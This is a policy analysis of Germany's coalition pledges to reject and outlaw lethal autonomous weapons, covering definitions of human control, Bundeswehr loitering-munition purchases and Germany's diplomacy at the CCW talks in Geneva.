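# Germany's coalition pledges of 2018 and 2021 to reject and ban lethal autonomous weapons

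## What the coalition agreements say about autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. States disagree about what exactly the term covers and whether to ban such weapons. In Germany, three successive governing coalitions took a position in their coalition agreements. In 2013 the Christian Democrats (the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) promised to work to outlaw fully automated weapons. In 2018 the same parties wrote that they reject autonomous weapons removed from human control and want to outlaw them worldwide. The SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP made a similar pledge in 2021. Critics say that the governments formed in 2018 and 2021 then did too little at the UN talks in Geneva. Whether they are right depends partly on what the parties had promised, which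 was worded differently in each agreement.

### Coalition agreements and their force

German elections seldom give one party a majority of seats, so parties that want to govern together first negotiate a joint programme, the coalition agreement (Koalitionsvertrag). According to *Koalitionsvereinbarungen und Koalitionsausschüsse* (2025), a chapter of the data handbook of the Bundestag, the German parliament, such agreements set the conditions, on both posts and policy, for forming a government and supporting it in parliament. They range from oral understandings and exchanges of letters to contract-like documents, signed or unsigned. The agreements discussed here are long, public, contract-like documents signed by the parties. In 2013, for example, the CDU, CSU and SPD signed on 16 December, after the SPD had put the text to a vote of its members, as Hildebrandt and Weichold note in *Politikwechsel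 sieht anders aus*.

A coalition agreement (Koalitionsvertrag) is politically binding, but courts will not enforce it, even though Vertrag means contract. A partner who feels cheated can obstruct other business or leave the coalition, and outsiders have no claim. In *Mehr Fortschritt wagen* (2021), the SPD, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen and FDP described their agreement as the "Arbeitsgrundlage" (working basis) of their coalition. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research institute, points out that publishing such a text makes it a benchmark, and that civil society organisations often check what the government has carried out, for instance halfway through the term. However, in Darmstädter Signal's *Koalitionsvertrag CDU/CSU* (2013), a commentary from the peace movement, Ulrich Frey remarked that the agreements of 2005 and 2009 had not determined what those governments did in practice.

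### The forum in Geneva

None of the pledges specifies where Germany should pursue a ban. In practice it has done so through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In November 2013, just after the CDU/CSU and SPD had put a first pledge into their draft agreement, the CCW's member states decided to begin talks on autonomous weapons the following year, as the defence blog Augen geradeaus reported in *Anlauf für Verbot von „Killer-Robotern“ in der UN-Waffenkonvention* (2013). Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all member states, has led the discussion. The group decides by consensus, so any one of more than 120 governments can hold up a report or stop a move towards a treaty. Germany therefore cannot bring about a worldwide ban alone.

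### The texts side by side

The 2018 pledge is on page 151 of CDU, CSU and SPD's *Ein neuer Aufbruch für Europa*, in the version of 7 February 2018. The 2021 pledge is on page 145 of that year's agreement. Frey quotes a 2013 forerunner in full. The foreign and defence chapter of the 2025 agreement, CDU, CSU and SPD's *Verantwortung für Deutschland*, contains no comparable pledge.

| Agreement | The weapons | The promise |
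|---|---|---|
| 2013: CDU/CSU, SPD | "vollautomatisierter Waffensysteme […], die dem Menschen die Entscheidung über den Waffeneinsatz entziehen" (fully automated weapon systems that take the decision to use weapons away from humans) | "sich für eine völkerrechtliche Ächtung […] einsetzen" (to work for outlawing them under international law) |
| 2018: CDU/CSU, SPD | "Autonome Waffensysteme, die der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind" (autonomous weapon systems that are removed from human control) | "lehnen wir ab" (we reject); "Wir wollen sie weltweit ächten" (we want to outlaw them worldwide) |
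| 2021: SPD, Greens, FDP | "Letale Autonome Waffensysteme, die vollständig der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind" (lethal autonomous weapon systems that are completely removed from human control) | "lehnen wir ab" (we reject); "Deren internationale Ächtung treiben wir aktiv voran" (we are actively advancing their international outlawing) |
| 2025: CDU/CSU, SPD | No sentence on autonomous weapons in the foreign and defence chapter | A general commitment to arms control, as a "long-term goal" |

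### Which weapons the words cover

The wording changed from "fully automated" in 2013 to "autonomous" in 2018. Engineers often call a machine automatic when it follows a fixed sequence and autonomous when it adapts to what it senses, so the later word fits the subject of the Geneva talks better. The change in the relative clause probably matters more. In 2013 the parties objected to weapons that take the decision to use force away from people. One can apply that test to a single attack by asking who decided on it. In 2018 the test became whether the weapon as a whole lies outside human Verfügung. English versions usually translate Verfügung as "control", but the everyday German word for control is Kontrolle, and Verfügung is closer to having something at one's disposal.

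The 2013 and 2018 wordings could apply differently to a weapon that picks its own targets after a commander switches it on, confines it to an area and keeps the ability to recall it. Under the 2013 wording, there is a good case that the machine has taken over the decision. Under the 2018 wording, one can reply that the weapon is still at the commander's disposal. Neither sentence comes with a definition that would settle the matter, and the negotiators may well have seen no difference between the two.

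The 2021 agreement adds both "letale" ("lethal") and "vollständig" ("fully"). On a literal reading, "lethal" excludes weapons meant only to destroy equipment, such as a system that shoots down incoming missiles. But the agreement also capitalizes "Autonome", and German adjectives are capitalized mid-sentence only when they are part of a name. This suggests that the drafters were adopting the UN's term. If so, "lethal" covers whatever it covers in that term, and states at the UN talks in Geneva have not agreed on what that is.

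Adding "completely" makes a bigger difference. Under the 2018 wording, a reader could argue that a weapon is already removed from human control if nobody can intervene at the moment of attack. The added word means that any remaining human role, such as setting the task beforehand or being able to switch the weapon off, can be used to argue that the pledge does not cover the weapon. The pledge therefore covers fewer weapons on paper, but policy may not have changed, because the government takes the pledges to cover only weapons that operate entirely outside human control. If ministers already read the 2018 sentence that way, the change mainly took away their critics' argument for a broader reading.

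SWP (2019), a Berlin institute that advises parliament and government on foreign policy, had argued that to live up to its aim of outlawing LAWS, the government should first define "human control", for example in a defence ministry strategy paper. It said a definition would make it possible to regulate the development and use of such weapons internationally. In 2021 the parties instead put a stronger adverb before the term and left it undefined.

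### What the parties promised to do

The German word Ächtung comes from the medieval Acht, which put a person outside the protection of the law. Applied to weapons, it can mean a treaty that forbids them or a shared condemnation with no legal force. Verbot, the ordinary word for a prohibition, appears in none of the pledges. It does appear in the same paragraph as the 2021 pledge, but only in the names of the existing conventions on biological and chemical weapons, so its use there proves little.

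The 2013 agreement used the adjective "völkerrechtlich" (under international law), which removed most of the ambiguity about whether the ban should be binding, since it is hard to see how a non-binding declaration could outlaw a weapon under international law. The 2018 and 2021 agreements dropped the adjective. They used "weltweit" (worldwide) and "international" respectively, which describe how far the ban should reach but don't specify the kind of instrument.

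The coalitions' pledges on explosive weapons suggest that this openness was real. Just above the sentence on autonomous weapons, the 2018 coalition parties wrote that they wanted the use of explosive weapons in densely populated areas "geächtet", and gave the barrel bombs dropped in Syria as their example. The 2021 coalition promised to support a political declaration on the same subject, meaning a non-binding joint statement. The comparison is limited because the two coalitions had only the SPD in common, but it shows that a German government could go from demanding the Ächtung of a practice to backing a declaration against it, apparently without seeing a contradiction. Germany and France had proposed a political declaration on autonomous weapons in 2017, a few months before the 2018 agreement. The 2018 wording allows for that proposal, while the 2013 wording would have been hard to reconcile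 with it.

The verbs also changed. The 2013 verb, "sich einsetzen", means to work or speak up for something. The 2018 verb, "wollen", states an aim, which a government can sincerely hold while doing little about it. The 2021 wording, "treiben wir aktiv voran" ("we actively advance"), describes conduct in the present tense. That pledge can be checked against what Germany proposed in a given year and which states it tried to persuade. If it did very little, the government broke its word, even if other states blocked the result. In the sentence just before this pledge, the parties "want" to bring armed drones more firmly into international control regimes, so they chose a stronger verb for autonomous weapons than for drones.

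The 2021 pledge to work "actively" towards a ban promises more effort than the 2018 "want", but it sets no date and names no forum or type of agreement. The word "completely" also means that the 2021 pledge covers, on paper, a smaller class of weapons.

### The drone sentences beside the pledges

Each of the three pledges is next to a line about armed drones, and in 2013 both appeared in the same sentence. According to Frey's commentary, the CDU/CSU entered the 2013 negotiations wanting to buy unmanned aircraft for reconnaissance and combat, and the question was highly contentious. In the compromise, the parties rejected illegal killings with armed drones, promised to work for including armed unmanned aircraft in arms control, and called for fully automated weapons to be outlawed. They also agreed to examine the legal, ethical and security questions carefully before deciding to buy new kinds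 of weapon systems. Frey concluded that this did not outlaw combat drones but did prevent Germany from buying them during that term. On this account, the first pledge on autonomous weapons was part of a bargain about armed drones, which the armed forces could have bought at the time. Rejecting fully automated systems was probably a minor concession for the CDU/CSU by comparison.

The 2018 coalition agreement placed its pledge on autonomous weapons in a section on disarmament and restrictive arms exports. The pledge was followed by a commitment that Germany would keep working to bring armed drones under disarmament and arms control regimes. The 2021 coalition agreement repeated this aim alongside broader ones. It called for a disarmament "offensive", sought a leading role in strengthening disarmament initiatives, and promised early arms control initiatives on new weapons technology, including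 AI.

Four pages after its pledge, the same coalition agreed to allow the Bundeswehr's drones to be armed during its term, under binding and transparent conditions, arguing that armed drones can help protect soldiers on missions abroad. This does not contradict the rejection of autonomous weapons, since a person can fly an armed drone remotely and decide when it fires. But it made the boundary between the two more important. The 2013 coalition had postponed buying combat drones and rejected fully automated weapons in the same passage. The 2021 coalition accepted armed drones under conditions but still rejected autonomous weapons, so the distinction now depended heavily on the undefined phrase about human control.

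### The agreement of 2025

When the CDU, CSU and SPD negotiated again in 2025, their working group on foreign affairs, defence, development and human rights included a pledge in its March draft. The draft, *Koalitionsverhandlungen CDU, CSU & SPD* (2025), sets the goal of a worldwide Ächtung of "vollautonomer Systeme", fully autonomous systems that act "gänzlich außerhalb menschlicher Kontrolle" (entirely outside human control). This wording would have been clearer about its limits than the earlier pledges. It combined the worldwide reach of the 2018 pledge with an equivalent of the word "completely" from 2021, and it replaced Verfügung with the plainer Kontrolle.

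The sentence was in square brackets, which seem to mark passages in the draft that the negotiators had not agreed on. Brackets also enclose rival versions of the paragraphs on Israel and on conscription, and the conscription versions appear under the note "nicht geeint" (not agreed). The draft does not show who proposed the sentence or who objected to it.

The pledge is missing from the foreign and defence chapter of the final agreement. The chapter also omits other parts of the same bracketed paragraph, including the long-term goal of a world without nuclear weapons, a call to prevent an arms race in space, and a demand for international rules of conduct on AI and in cyberspace. The parties kept a single sentence: "Unser langfristiges Ziel bleibt das Bekenntnis zu Rüstungskontrolle und Nichtverbreitung sowie Abrüstung" (our long-term goal remains the commitment to arms control, non-proliferation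 and disarmament). It comes directly after a statement that the threat facing Germany makes higher defence spending necessary. The pledge thus seems to have been dropped as part of a general cut to the arms control passage, and there is little sign that the negotiators singled out autonomous weapons.

The pledge is missing from the chapter where one would expect it, but the subject may still come up elsewhere in the agreement, which runs to more than 140 pages and also covers AI under digital policy and research. Leaving the pledge out also does not amount to a decision against a ban. The chapter contains no pledge that critics could hold the new coalition to, but it does not announce a change in Germany's position at the UN.

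The chapter is more definite on military technology. The parties undertake to promote future technologies for the Bundeswehr, including AI and unmanned systems, and bring them into service. The March draft listed unmanned systems without further description, but in the final version the parties added "auch kampffähige" ("including ones able to fight") in brackets.

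## Which weapons count as beyond human control

None of the coalitions defined the human control on which their pledges depend, so the best guide is what ministers later told parliament. The government must reply in writing to written questions from groups in the Bundestag, and in two such replies, from July 2018 and April 2026, it explained which weapons Germany rejects. They form a small class, much smaller than what the Red Cross and many specialists call autonomous weapons.

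### The government's definition

The Greens, then in opposition, asked about the 2018 pledge a few months after the coalition took office. The reply from the Bundesregierung (federal government), *Regulierung von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (2018), limits all its answers to lethal autonomous weapons that are "zukünftig denkbare" (conceivable in the future) and "gänzlich entzogen" (wholly removed) from human power to decide over life and death. The government understood the term used in Geneva to exclude weapons built on autonomous "Teil-Funktionalitäten" (partial functions), such as systems that clear mines or dispose of explosives, and military protection systems. It therefore already read the 2018 pledge narrowly, three years before the next coalition included the word "completely" in its own pledge.

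This reading shaped the government's answer when the Greens asked whether a French plan to spend €100 million a year on AI for weapons was compatible with France and Germany's joint proposal in Geneva. The government replied that France opposed developing lethal autonomous weapons, but that this did not rule out research on AI for weapons with autonomous functions or partial functions.

When asked to list the Bundeswehr's autonomous and partly autonomous weapons, the government said there were none. It said the Bundeswehr's weapons were either remote-controlled or automated, meaning that they follow preprogrammed algorithms, and so did not decide over life and death on their own. This is hard to reconcile with the opening remark, where ministers gave protection systems as an example of weapons with autonomous partial functions. The Bundeswehr has air defences, such as Patriot, that seem to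 fit that description. Calling them automated removes the contradiction only if there is a firm line between automated and autonomous weapons.

The same document also contains a broader formula. When the Greens asked how much autonomy the government would accept in its own weapons, it answered that it rejects systems that take the decision to use weapons against people away from humans. This formula omits the word "wholly" and is close to the test in the 2013 pledge. It could cover a weapon that picks its own victim after a soldier launches it, but it would not cover one that attacks only unoccupied equipment. Ministers referred back to this answer four times, including when they described their aims for Geneva, so the wording was probably not a mistake. However, their opening remark limits everything that follows, so they could still insist on the narrower reading.

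The government that took office in 2025 has kept the position. The right-wing opposition party AfD asked how Germany could argue for bans in Geneva while helping NATO to develop technical standards for autonomous systems. In *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the government distinguished between weapons with automated functions, those with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It rejects only the fully autonomous ones and works internationally for a "Verbot" (ban) on them, whereas the pledges used the word "Ächtung". For systems with autonomous functions, it wants "Regelungen" (rules).

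Unlike in 2018, the government now has a category for weapons that perform some functions autonomously while a person remains in charge. It did not explain what being in charge requires, although whether Germany wants to regulate a weapon or ban it depends on this. In 2018 it had called agreement on minimum standards of effective human control a central element of the Geneva discussion, but it proposed none in its answer.

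### The Red Cross definition and the targeting cycle

Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, told a Bundestag subcommittee that the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, both define autonomous weapons by what they do. Under this functional definition, according to his *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* (2019), a weapon is fully autonomous if, after someone activates it, it completes the whole process of attacking a target without human control.

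Soldiers call this process the targeting cycle. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), in *Präventive Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme*, the SWP study that urged the government to define human control, describe the US military's version for targets that turn up during an operation:

1. Find: search a set area for possible targets that meet certain criteria.
2. Fix: pin down a target.
3. Track: follow it.
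4. Target: take aim, after weighing legal questions such as proportionality and likely harm to bystanders.
5. Engage: attack.
6. Assess: evaluate the result, after which the cycle may begin again.

Software that helps find, pinpoint and track targets, for instance by steering a drone or analysing its pictures, causes little controversy. The Red Cross calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions". At these points the law of war requires someone to tell soldiers from civilians and to judge whether the expected harm is proportionate. Dahlmann and Dickow argue that engineers cannot turn such abstract concepts into rules for a machine, and that even if they could, the law would still place these duties on people.

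The two definitions differ mainly in how they treat activation. Under the functional definition, what matters is whether a person chooses the target after the weapon is switched on. Under the German definition, switching the weapon on can itself count as the human control that keeps it out of the rejected class. *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a technology assessment written for the Bundestag, quotes the US version of the functional definition, which covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". That version also includes weapons whose operator can step in and override them.

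A functional definition is simple but broad. It covers Harpy, an Israeli drone that has been in service for many years. Harpy flies over an area, searches for radar signals that match a stored pattern, and dives onto the source. Many people call it automated rather than autonomous because it has little computing power and follows a fairly rigid program. Taken literally, a purely functional definition would even include a landmine, which explodes when the weight on it passes a threshold, according to the Bundestag assessment. The assessment prefers a description that combines weak or absent human control with the ability to respond purposefully to unforeseen events in a complex environment. It states that, by this standard, autonomous weapons did not yet exist in 2020.

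Sauer accepts that the functional definition includes old weapons, because in his view full autonomy is neither new nor always a problem. He objects more to the German distinction between automated and autonomous weapons, because there is no sharp technical line between them. Forces can also retrofit old weapons with new software, so nobody will be able to tell from the outside how autonomous a weapon is. The Bundestag assessment also treats the terms as points on a continuum. If that is right, the government's statement that the Bundeswehr has only automated and remote-controlled weapons depends largely on its choice of words.

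### Four cases

The table applies both definitions to four kinds of weapon. One is the loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. The German column combines the answers of 2018 and 2026, and some entries are inferences because the government has not ruled on each case individually.

| Weapon | German government | Red Cross definition |
|---|---|---|
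| Remotely piloted armed drone | Not rejected | Not autonomous |
| Automatic defence against incoming rockets | Not rejected | Autonomous |
| Loitering munition that picks its target after losing its radio link | Probably not rejected, but open to dispute | Autonomous |
| Drone swarm too fast for individual approval | Unclear; depends on what counts as human control | Autonomous, if software selects the targets |

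With a remotely piloted drone, a person chooses the target and fires, so the definitions agree that it is under human control. But the operator may have less control than it seems. Dahlmann and Dickow warn about assistance systems that filter the data and offer the operator a set of options. Operators probably cannot always understand how the software arrived at those options, and they are likely to rely on it more as the volume of data grows.

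Defences against rockets and shells have so little time to react that they may have to fire without waiting for a person. The German government does not count protection systems as weapons beyond human control. *Künstliche Intelligenz in den Streitkräften* (Sauer 2018) classifies the Bundeswehr's Patriot system as fully autonomous because it can perform both critical functions by itself. But Sauer would let the Bundeswehr keep using it, because destroying an incoming missile raises few legal or ethical problems. He proposed that such defences should fire only under time pressure and at inanimate military objects that are attacking directly, repeat a few predictable actions, operate where the risk to civilians is very low, and stay fixed to a ship or a camp. Sauer and the government therefore almost entirely agree on policy for these defences, although they classify them differently.

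The loitering munition is harder to classify. A remote-controlled drone that loses its radio link usually has to abandon its mission, which can endanger the soldiers relying on it, unless software can finish the attack alone. Once the software takes over, nobody approves the target and nobody can call the drone back, so the weapon is autonomous in the functional sense. A single government document supports two opposing answers on whether it is beyond human control. The German government could say that a soldier decided to launch the drone, chose the area and specified what it should look for, so it is not "wholly" removed from human decision. A critic could answer that the 2018 remark concerns the power to decide over life and death, and that no human has that power when someone's life depends on it. If the drone picked out a vehicle with people inside, the broader 2018 formula would seem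 to rule it out.

The American rules do little to clarify what it means to select a target. They class a weapon as semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, if it attacks individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human has selected. A commander who tells a drone to destroy any tank in a certain valley has arguably selected a group. The Bundestag assessment criticizes the rules for not defining selection or the operator, and it raises the possibility that even the programmer who chose the training data counts as an operator.

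One person cannot check dozens of targets in a few seconds, so the operator of a fast swarm becomes a supervisor even if the radio link works. On a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which the Bundestag assessment reproduces, this is the level at which the machine selects and attacks targets and the human can at most overrule it. According to the assessment, Human Rights Watch treats such a weapon as fully autonomous in practice if the supervisor has little real influence. A person who can only stop the whole swarm does not decide on any particular strike, though the German government could say that a swarm with a working stop command has autonomous functions under human control. It can also be unclear which part of the system did what, because one drone may identify a target and another attack it.

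In 2026 the AfD asked the government whether defences against swarms would become less effective in situations where meaningful human control is no longer possible. The government replied that there was no such danger and that the Bundeswehr always uses AI in accordance with the law and its rules of engagement. It did not say whether a person would have to approve each shot.

### The Bundeswehr's loitering munitions

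Of these cases, the loitering munition is now the most pressing for Germany, because the Bundeswehr is buying thousands of these drones. It ordered a first batch for testing in April 2025, reportedly Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus, according to Calibre Defence's *Bundeswehr’s 45th Panzer Brigade to get loitering munitions*. On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved large contracts with both German start-ups.

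The defence ministry proposed spending €4.3 billion on the two contracts, as IMI, an anti-militarist research group, reported before the vote. The Bundestag's budget committee capped each contract at €1 billion and required the ministry to seek new approval for anything beyond that, according to Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). The initial orders were worth €540 million, but the plans extend to tens of thousands of drones, as dpa's *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026) reported. STARK (2026) expects to deliver several thousand within two years of passing the Bundeswehr's qualification tests. It says Virtus has a range of more than 130 kilometres and can fly for up to 90 minutes.

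On 15 April the committee approved a third purchase. Janes, a defence publisher, links it to Rheinmetall's FV-014, which carries a 4-kilogram warhead up to 100 kilometres and can fly for 70 minutes. The contract could reach almost €2.4 billion, starting with a firm order of almost €300 million, according to DefenseMirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026).

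Höller (2026) reported in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that both start-ups' drones had passed tests with live warheads by November 2026. But the firm orders so far cover only qualification, and orders for series production must wait, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). The Bundeswehr expects first deliveries before the end of the year and wants to equip its armoured brigade in Lithuania from 2027.

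The Bundeswehr has described human approval only briefly. In a press text published as CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), it said that the drones can stay over an area, find targets and attack them "nach Entscheidung durch den Bediener" (after a decision by the operator). DW's *Budget panel approves drone deal for Lithuania brigade* (2026) likewise describes drones that wait until an operator orders an attack. The drones are not autonomous under either definition when used this way.

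The press text does not explain what happens if an enemy jams the radio link. It also does not say whether the drone is technically unable to attack without the operator's approval or whether approval is only required by a rule that the Bundeswehr could change. This matters because a software update may be enough to turn one kind of weapon into the other. The government has meanwhile told parliament that it considers AI-supported weapons necessary and that AI-supported loitering munitions help make NATO's deterrence credible.

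IMI called the purchase the Bundeswehr's first of explicit attack drones and complained that it prompted hardly any political debate, only a discussion of whether the drones work. The budget committee also argued about Stark's ownership, with the Greens objecting to the American investor Peter Thiel's stake, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*.

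### Is there anything in the rejected class?

People build, deploy and activate every weapon. If any one of those acts counts as human control, no weapon is wholly beyond it, and Germany has pledged to ban something that cannot exist. One can imagine exceptions, such as a machine that stays in the field for months, selects its own missions and does not respond to recall orders, but armies have little reason to want one. Sauer made a similar point about a 2014 Bundeswehr concept paper, which reserved the word "autonomous" for weapons that make up new rules and act unpredictably. He remarked that forces like the Bundeswehr would not use such weapons anyway.

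The government's statements support this objection. In 2018 it described the weapons as conceivable in the future and said it was neither researching them nor planning to. Germany therefore gave up very little by rejecting them. A definition that covers only total loss of control may also exclude the more likely danger. Dahlmann and Dickow expect people to hand over decisions gradually, one assistance system at a time, so no single step would have to make a weapon "fully" autonomous.

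The case for the narrow definition is that states might agree to it. Dahlmann and Dickow reported in 2019 that most members of the CCW, including Germany, did not want a definition that includes weapons they already have. Few governments would give up their defences against rockets. According to the Bundestag assessment, a treaty without the leading military powers would be of little help, and less ambitious prohibitions might persuade more of them to join. States have also banned a weapon before it came into general use, with the CCW protocol on blinding lasers in the 1990s. On this view, a ban on a class with almost no weapons in it stops anyone from adding to it later, and rules can deal with the weapons outside it. The two-tier approach, which Germany came to support in Geneva, is based on this reasoning.

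That seems a fair argument against banning everything that is autonomous in the functional sense, but it is weaker support for a banned class as small as Germany's. Sauer proposed exempting defences against munitions and otherwise limiting software to selecting targets, which a person would then have to approve for attack. Dahlmann and Dickow discussed a cut-off date that would spare existing weapons, although they saw that software updates could undermine it. Either approach could ban a loitering munition that finds and attacks targets on its own, without banning Patriot. The United States and Russia would probably have resisted these versions too, since in 2018 both opposed any regulation. The narrow definition is therefore easier to defend as a negotiating position than as an account of what Germany finds unacceptable. The broader 2018 formula, about decisions to use weapons against people,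 is a better guide to that.

Much then depends on the rules for weapons outside the ban. Many campaigners and some states want these rules to require "meaningful human control". The Bundestag assessment explains this as requiring that the operator have adequate information about an attack's aim, effects and context, that a person actively start the attack, and that those responsible be answerable for the consequences. Launching a loitering munition might count as starting the attack, but the information requirement is harder to meet, since an operator who has lost contact cannot know what is near the target when the drone strikes. Such a rule could therefore prohibit much of what the German definition allows. The government has told parliament that it wants rules, but neither of its answers commits it to this one.

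## What Germany did at the Geneva talks to obtain a ban

The 2018 and 2021 coalitions promised to work for an Ächtung (outlawing) of autonomous weapons but did not specify its form. States can outlaw a weapon in several ways, some legally binding and some not. Germany first proposed a non-binding declaration and later supported a ban on one class of autonomous weapons, with rules for the rest.

### Ways to outlaw a weapon

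A binding treaty is the strongest form of ban. Willing states can negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Germany belongs to both treaties. No state can veto such a treaty, but it binds only the states that join, and they can leave. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland moved to quit the mine ban because of the threat from Russia, according to the German government's annual arms control report, *Jahresbericht Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025* (2026).

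States can also add a protocol to the CCW. The convention has five, as Løvold explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). The newest, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the usual model for one on autonomous weapons. A protocol is as binding as any other treaty on the states that accept it. All member states must agree before the CCW can adopt one, but each then decides whether to be bound. A government can therefore block a protocol that it could have declined to join.

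A political declaration has no legal force. States can agree on one faster than on a treaty, and governments that would never sign a treaty may accept it, but a state that breaks it faces only political consequences. A code of conduct is usually non-binding too, but it sets out in more detail than a declaration how armed forces should behave.

Germany could also have banned these weapons by national law. When the Greens asked about this in 2018, the federal government replied that it planned no law to carry out the coalition agreement, because international humanitarian law (the law of war) and arms control agreements already bound Germany. None of those agreements prohibits autonomous weapons as such, so Germany's rejection of them remained a policy that a later government could change without asking parliament.

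### Chairing the informal talks

The German government told the Greens that the informal working group in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) came about in 2014 largely on German initiative, although France chaired the first meeting. Germany coordinated one of the topics that year and chaired the group in 2015 and 2016. The government says that it played a decisive part in framing the discussion, and that the group's progress enabled states to agree in 2016 to set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), with a mandate to develop options for regulation.

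A chair influences how governments come to understand a new subject, for example by choosing the topics and drafting the report. But other states expect a chair to stay neutral, so Germany could hardly have used the position to campaign for a ban. Its two years as chair are good evidence that it took the subject seriously, but weaker evidence that it was trying to outlaw the weapons "under international law", as its parties had promised in 2013.

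### The Franco-German paper of 2017

Germany put forward a plan in November 2017, when the GGE first met. In a joint working paper (CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.4), France and Germany proposed that states move in stages. The Bundesregierung later summarized the proposals as follows:

1. A political declaration by the CCW's member states, establishing the principle of effective human control.
2. Transparency measures that build on the declaration.
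3. A body of scientific advisers within the CCW, through which states would exchange information about new technology.
4. A military code of conduct, as a further step.

None of these steps would have legally banned the weapons. The government said the paper could bridge the gap between states with very different interests and keep the talks from stalling as positions hardened. In 2017 and 2018 France and Germany also invited all member states and civil society groups to workshops on the options.

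According to the government's summary, the declaration was to lay down effective human control over "all future lethal autonomous weapons systems". This is odd, because in the same document the government defines these as weapons wholly removed from human decisions over life and death, which by definition nobody can effectively control. Read strictly, the declaration would have been an indirect promise not to build such weapons. Twenty questions later, the government described the principle as applying to "all future weapons systems", which makes more sense. That would also have been a considerably larger commitment, covering the loitering munitions and air defences that Germany does not count as fully autonomous.

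### Why Germany did not press for a ban in 2018

The new coalition had just promised to outlaw autonomous weapons worldwide, so the Greens asked what position it would take to the GGE's meeting in August 2018. The federal government answered that it still aimed to outlaw the weapons, but that this did not currently seem achievable ("durchsetzbar") because CCW states held such different positions. It would therefore look for steps that every member state could be encouraged to take. It first wanted the GGE to get a mandate to negotiate a political declaration, with transparency measures and a code of conduct to follow. It conceded that the talks had so far fallen short of its aims.

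A ban was not achievable in the CCW at the time, because the United States and Russia opposed any regulation and either could block a protocol under the consensus rule. The same rule applied to the declaration that France and Germany proposed as a compromise, and the opponents were not prepared to accept that either. In November 2018, CCW states extended the discussions without a mandate to negotiate anything, and the CCW has never adopted the declaration.

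In July 2018 the government told the Greens that the Franco-German options were the only concrete suggestions so far for the GGE's further work. The following month Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed an alternative, a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, but Germany did not join them. The Greens had asked whether Germany would support a formal mandate to negotiate a ban from 2019. The government did not answer the question and referred them to its remarks on how other states had received the Franco-German paper.

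### The guiding principles and the research panel

The CCW came closest to a declaration with a list of eleven guiding principles, which the GGE agreed on in August 2019 and the member states endorsed that November. They affirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They also call for a responsible chain of human command and control. Germany and France promoted the principles through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a loose group of states that they led. In April 2020 Germany hosted an online conference, the Berlin Forum, on how to develop the principles further.

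The principles achieved part of the first step set out in the 2017 paper. States accepted in writing that people must answer for what these weapons do, but not that a person must have effective control over an individual attack, which was the central idea of the Franco-German declaration. A commander can be responsible for a weapon after losing any ability to influence it. The principles are also not binding, and Russia and the United States could accept them without changing any weapons programme.

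Germany also funded the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of experts led by the Berlin institute SWP. According to the German government, iPRAW presented its findings on the margins of the GGE's sessions, which brought scientific advice directly into the talks. The panel was a modest version of the advisory body proposed in 2017 that Germany could set up without anyone else's consent. The government has since supported other expert work on military AI, including a 2025 conference of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

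### The two-tier approach

France and Germany outlined a different plan in 2021, before the SPD, Greens and FDP took office. In July 2022 they set it out in more detail with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The group of supporters later changed and grew. The government's annual report for 2025 describes Germany as working "with France and a group of eleven states" for a "zweistufiger Ansatz" (two-tier approach).

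The first tier would ban fully autonomous weapons, as the government narrowly defines them. The second would regulate weapons that have autonomous functions but stay under human control. Under the 2022 version, states would have to keep humans responsible and accountable throughout such a weapon's life, retain appropriate human control over it, and take measures to reduce risks such as malfunction or harm to civilians.

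The two-tier approach goes further than the declaration planned in 2017. It would prohibit some weapons outright and give states specific duties for the others, while the declaration would have stated one principle for all the weapons under discussion. The two-tier approach also covers weapons that armies are buying, which the German government had treated as outside the subject in 2018.

The report for 2025 does not specify whether Germany wants a treaty, which a ban and a set of rules suggest, or a non-binding text. It also gives no target date. Since the banned class is so small, the strictness of the second tier matters more. "Appropriate" human control could mean that an operator must approve each target, or only that a commander has set sensible limits before launch.

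Germany had a proposal and recruited partners for it, which is more than the 2018 pledge demanded. It is unclear whether this is what the 2021 coalition meant by "actively advancing" an international Ächtung, since the coalition developed a policy it had inherited. In 2025 the German government described Germany as a "Brückenbauerin" (bridge-builder) between negotiating positions, almost the same image it had used for the Franco-German paper seven years earlier.

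### Votes in New York and the draft text of 2025

Since 2023 the UN General Assembly has also dealt with autonomous weapons. It votes by majority, so no state has a veto, but its resolutions are not binding. Germany voted for the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The Assembly used the first to ask the UN secretary-general to collect states' views, the second to set up consultations in New York open to all UN members, and the third to urge the CCW's experts to finish their work with a view to future negotiations.

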